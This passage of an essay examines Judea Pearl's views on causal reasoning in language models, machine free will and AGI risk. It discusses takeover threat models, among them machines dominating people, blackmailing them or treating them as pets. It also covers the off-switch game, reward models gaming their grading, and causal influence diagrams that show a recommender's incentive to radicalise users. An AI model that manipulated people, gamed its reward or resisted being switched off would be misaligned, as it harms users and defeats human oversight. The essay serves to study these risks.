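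The models were much better at interpreting good evidence than at collecting it. Liu and colleagues gave one mid-range model the results of properly controlled experiments, and it found the right structure in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from badly controlled experiments, it succeeded in 9. When given a five-step procedure, three other models ran controlled experiments that they had never tried unprompted, but still did not catch up with stronger models.

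Whether this refutes Pearl's prediction depends on what he means by "without access to internet articles". If he means articles about the system under study, it does, because nobody has written about variables with random names, and with enough budget the models found the structure in about three quarters of rounds. If he means a machine that has never learned from human writing, it does not, because these models had already learned what an experiment is from their training texts. But that stricter test excludes every language model by definition.

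Both benchmarks are also simpler than the smoking question. Someone has already chosen the variables, and *Causal Discovery Bench* has no hidden common causes, which are the main difficulty in real medical records. Neither benchmark includes a level-three question.

### Learning from books

Human scientists would also do badly on the stricter test, since they get most of their causal knowledge from books and teachers. Pearl accepts this. He told Mackenzie that learning from text is like learning from teachers who could not experiment and had learned from books, and that "You can learn a lot of causal information from books." He still thinks humans differ from language models, because humans are born with a causal template and update it with what they learn. He told The Peterman Post that a baby in a crib becomes quite intelligent by playing with toys, without the internet.

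The example of the baby shows that a learner can do without text, but a system trained on text may still have a template. In their 2020 debate, Pearl and Bengio agreed that a learner needs some built-in structure. Training might give a network the structure that evolution gave the baby. The experiments suggest that language models do have some such structure, but that it works poorly. A model that finds the right structure in 14 of 15 unfamiliar systems is fitting new evidence into some causal framework, while one that ends up with a hypothesis its own data contradict has failed to update its framework.

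Pearl accepts that the knowledge could come from a source other than people. The interviewer, Ryan Peterman, asked whether a fleet of robots could supply the missing knowledge by running experiments and feeding the results back into a language model. Pearl answered "Sure", and said that he would still want to know how humans do it.

Recent research by AI systems is hard to describe as summarising. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by themselves) that researched how to make other models behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable faults, including deception, in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A summary of what researchers already think should not outperform them. In November, however, the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found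 that they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

The difference may be how easily a system can check its work. When a fault is measurable, an agent can try many methods and keep whatever lowers the score, without much understanding of why it works. Open-ended research gives less such feedback. Epoch AI's complaint about first attempts also resembles a result in *CausaLab*, where models settled on an answer with half their experiments unused.

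### Pearl's proposed combination

Pearl wants to combine language models with a causal calculus. The language model would estimate probabilities from limited samples, which he places at level one. The calculus would handle interventions (level two) and counterfactuals (level three). He told The Peterman Post that he saw no impediment to this combination reaching AGI.

The adjustment formula from the previous section shows how causal diagrams and machine learning could work together. The diagram determines which variables belong in Z, and we use data to estimate P(y | x, z), the chance of each outcome given the treatment and Z. If Z is a single yes-or-no fact, such as natural resistance to a disease, we can estimate this by counting patients. If Z contains a hundred test results, hardly any two patients match, but a neural network can estimate it by learning from similar patients. Pearl told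 causaLens that "we know exactly how to use" deep learning for this. In Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, he said that machine learning and causal inference could work "in symbiotic harmony".

This arrangement would work with any good estimator, so it makes little use of the causal knowledge that language models learn from text. Wu and Yu suggest using language models to draft causal diagrams and to find gaps in diagrams people draw. Kıcıman, a researcher at Microsoft, told Communications of the ACM that a language model can handle "the tedious, obvious parts" of designing a causal analysis. His approach had cut the time for that work by half.

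Neither arrangement addresses the weakness that Liu and colleagues found. Pearl's calculus can determine whether a particular experiment would answer a question, but something else must propose the experiment and decide whether it is worth running. In Liu and colleagues' tests, basic statistical tools helped several families of models considerably, while advanced tools added little for models that lacked the simpler skills. On the Causal Bandits Podcast, Pearl listed choosing the best next experiment among the problems still to explore. He also thinks AGI needs something like a baby's restless curiosity about its surroundings, and a causal calculus does not provide that.

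## Machine free will and the danger Pearl sees in AGI

Pearl expects machines that can answer level-three questions to also ask them about their own behaviour. "We're going to have robots with free will, absolutely," he told Quanta Magazine in 2018. In a 2019 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman, though, he said that neurons fire deterministically, to a first approximation, and that free will is an illusion. He assumes that evolution gave people this illusion because it is useful, and he wants to know what it does so that he can program it.

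### Regret as a way to learn

His main example is a team of robots playing soccer. One robot keeps the ball and loses it to a defender, and a teammate complains, "You should have passed me the ball". Suppose the robot has this model:

goal ← (pass and teammate free) or (dribble and defender slow)

The robot dribbled and didn't score, so it can infer that the defender was not slow. Its teammate says it was waiting for the ball, so the robot can also infer that the teammate was free. The robot keeps both facts fixed, replaces dribbling with passing, and recomputes the outcome, which is now a goal. Its regret is the gap between that outcome and what happened, and it can now correct whatever made it overlook the teammate.

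Pearl thinks telling a robot soccer player "You should have passed" is an efficient way to communicate, because a coach doesn't know the player's software and could not say which line to change. The coach points out the mistake and leaves the robot to find its cause. To do that, the robot needs a rough blueprint of its own abilities, beliefs and goals, which is also Pearl's definition of consciousness. The words "should have" imply that the player could have acted differently, so Pearl would take such talk between robots as the first sign that they have a sense of free will, and better soccer as the second. In 2024 he told the Causal Bandits Podcast that if we tested machines in many environments, those with the illusion of free will would outlast the rest, and we could then learn what advantage it gives.

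Part of this already exists in poker programs, which have used a method called counterfactual regret minimisation since 2007. The program plays simulated hands against itself, calculates how much more it would have won with each action it didn't take, and then chooses the better actions more often. Libratus, which used a version of this method, beat four leading professionals in 2017. The method works because the rules of poker determine what would have followed from a different bet. In their Wall Street Journal essay *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) allow that machines can reach the higher levels where the rules never change, as in chess. No fixed rules determine what a drunken pedestrian would have done if a self-driving car had not honked, so the car would need a causal model. The poker programs support Pearl's prediction that regret improves play, but they give no reason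 to think that a sense of free will adds anything to the calculation.

### Morality and evil

Pearl also thinks that counterfactuals can make machines moral. A machine with a model of itself can apply that model to a person, imagine that the person feels pain as it does, and so avoid hurting them, which Pearl calls compassion. He told Quanta Magazine that evil is the belief that your own greed or grievance overrides society's norms, and that we would recognise it in a robot that consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain those norms. He told the futurist Martin Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that he had only "basic sketches" of how to program any of this.

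The sketch of compassion doesn't explain why a machine would care about the pain it predicts. A torturer also needs to know what hurts, so that knowledge alone doesn't make a machine compassionate. Someone would still have to make it care, and a better causal model doesn't do that.

### From raising children to a new species

Pearl expressed both hope and worry about AI in 2018. The last chapter of *The Book of Why*, *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, treats the murderous machines in films such as *The Terminator* as evidence of the screenwriters' anxieties. The book ends by predicting that a robot able to tell good from evil would make many apocalyptic visions irrelevant. That year Pearl also told Ford that we are "breeding a new species of intelligent animals", which would be domesticated at first, like chickens and dogs, and would later act for themselves. He declined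 to discuss regulation because he didn't know how to be cautious without suppressing science. In 2019 he told Fridman that the new species might take over the world, and that he knew too little to say more.

Pearl sounded calmer by April 2022, when he told the Spanish magazine XL Semanal that machines would tell right from wrong as reliably as people do. He compared building them to raising children, which usually works, although any parent risks raising another Putin.

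In September 2023 he gave up that comparison. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie, because we already take a similar risk with teenagers, who think faster than we do. But AI, he said, would be like teenagers who are a hundred million times faster and have access to a hundred million times as much knowledge. At that speed, a year of thinking would take about a third of a second. Parents can correct a teenager because they see the mistakes one at a time and have years to respond. Elsewhere in the interview Pearl says a million and ten million, so the figure is not an estimate, but his argument depends only on the difference in speed being very large.

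He still expected AGI to have regret, but this no longer reassured him either. He said that however well we program a sense of responsibility, the new species might decide to dominate the world, as *Homo sapiens* did when it wiped out the Neanderthals. He added that dominating the world could be one of the small changes a machine scientist tests, and that the machine might find it fun.

Pearl distinguished this fear from a more ordinary one, that dictators and greedy businesses could already use ChatGPT to distort information and control part of a population. He wanted some regulation to keep the technology away from them, but he had no proposal for AGI. He said people could form a committee to regulate it, "but I don't know what that committee will ...". He wondered whether it was a blessing that ChatGPT was "so stupid", since it distracted society from building something more dangerous.

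### No guarantee of alignment

In January 2026 the writer Sam Harris asked Pearl about the old fear that a self-improving machine would escape human control. "I don't see any computational impediments to that horrifying dream," Pearl answered in Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). He said he could not imagine any design that would guarantee alignment with human survival.

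Harris raised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of keeping the machine permanently uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, had shown the appeal of this. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to a person who can switch the machine off. If the machine acts without asking, the average value is (10 − 6)/2 = 2. If it lets the person decide, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. A machine that aims at the person's benefit therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

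Pearl called Russell's idea "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop the new species from bypassing it. The calculation assumes that the machine aims to benefit the person, and Pearl doubts that anyone can guarantee it always will. His own argument has a similar gap, because seeing no impediment to a takeover means he cannot rule one out but shows little about how likely it is. He accepts this, and dismisses estimates such as 5% or 20% because nobody has a way to calculate them.

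### From curiosity to control

He had also told Harris that an intelligent system must play with its environment, like a baby in a crib, and that nothing would prevent it from playing with us. Later in 2026 he developed this into a fuller argument for The Peterman Post:

1. AGI needs a child's curiosity, because it must be able to learn about the world without relying on what people have written.
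2. Curiosity is a drive to control the environment. A baby stays restless until it has control, or the illusion of control.
3. People are part of the machine's environment, and they act outside its control.
4. The machine may therefore try to control people. Pearl imagines it turning us into pets, or learning our secrets and blackmailing us.

The second step combines two things that researchers have programmed separately. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a game-playing agent for errors in its own predictions, which led it towards whatever it could not yet predict. With no other reward, it learned to get through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. Such an agent stops seeking out a thing once it can predict it. Pearl's baby likewise goes back to its pacifier once it knows that green toys make noise and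 yellow ones don't.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv measured an agent's control by how much its actions can determine what it senses later. An agent with two buttons has one bit of control if the buttons have different effects, and none if they have the same effect. An agent driven to maximise this number has a lasting reason to stop people from disconnecting its buttons.

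A machine can be curious without wanting control for its own sake, but it often needs some control to find things out. In Pearl's theory, observation alone generally cannot establish what an action does, so a curious machine has to experiment, and it can only experiment on things it is able to change. A machine that wanted to find out by experiment how people respond to threats would have to threaten someone. It would not need to keep that power afterwards, and it could learn a good deal about people by asking them.

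Pearl supports the first step by comparing humans with monkeys. He says monkeys want bananas but are not curious about how bananas grow, and so they never discovered Maxwell's equations. But in 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with no food or other reward, and the monkeys learned to take it apart and kept working at it for days. If monkeys are curious too, something else must explain why only humans do physics.

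The language models in *CausaLab* offer better support, because they often stopped experimenting while their hypothesis was still wrong, when a restless machine would have continued. However, requiring a single check of the hypothesis raised the models' accuracy, so an instruction can partly replace a drive. Pearl calls the need for curiosity a hypothesis, but it also follows partly from his definition of AGI as something that acts like you and me, with an autonomy we would recognise as human. A machine could be very capable, and dangerous, without meeting that definition.

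Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees the danger in the kind of machine that Pearl treats as the tame alternative. He has long warned that AI systems could take over from humans. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Such a model is like Pearl's monkey, with a score in place of the banana. If people do the grading, controlling them is one way for the model to get a high score, even if it has no inborn urge to control anything.

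If Christiano is right, leaving out curiosity would not make AI safe. Pearl thinks leaving it out would also mean giving up on AGI, since we would no longer be building anything like ourselves. He considers curiosity dangerous, acknowledging that "if you program that, then you lose control", but he still wants to add it to AI. He told both interviewers that he continues his research because he wants to understand himself. Near the end of his interview with The Peterman Post, he wondered whether a just and almighty robot might make a good god, and said he had never thought of it before.

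### Causal influence diagrams

Pearl offers no method for preventing a machine from controlling people, but safety researchers have built one from his causal diagrams. A causal influence diagram adds variables for the decisions an agent makes and the utilities it tries to maximise. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere use such diagrams to work out what an agent would have an incentive to influence.

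One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show someone and earns a reward for each click. It starts with a model of the user's opinions, but the posts may change those opinions, and the new opinions affect what the user clicks on. The diagram therefore contains this path:

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

Suppose a user would click on 5 of the next 10 posts if their views stayed moderate, and on 8 if their views became extreme. The system can gain 3 clicks by making the user's views more extreme. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, which is possible whenever a diagram has a path from the decision through a variable to the utility.

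Their definition uses a level-three question: would the expected number of clicks change if the user saw the posts the system actually showed but held the opinions that other posts would have produced? If so, the system has an incentive to control those opinions.

Engineers can fix this by rewarding the system for the clicks it would expect from the user's original opinions, as recorded in its model. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. In the example, the system gets 5 whether or not the user becomes more extreme.

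The same analysis applies to a curious machine. If its reward depends on how much of its environment it controls, it could increase that reward by controlling the people around it. A reward for accurate predictions has a similar problem, because the machine could make people more predictable instead of understanding them better. Designers could reward it only for predicting things its actions cannot affect, but then it would have no reason to experiment.

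A diagram like this describes the reward designers wrote down, and it helps only if they have included every important path. It also assumes that the agent maximises that reward, while a trained system may have learned to pursue something else. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Everitt, addresses part of this problem. They assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and ask how well an observer who has seen only its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They derive the tightest bounds on its behaviour there that can be drawn from past behaviour alone. Agents with different internal models can behave identically in every situation tested so far and then differently in a new one.
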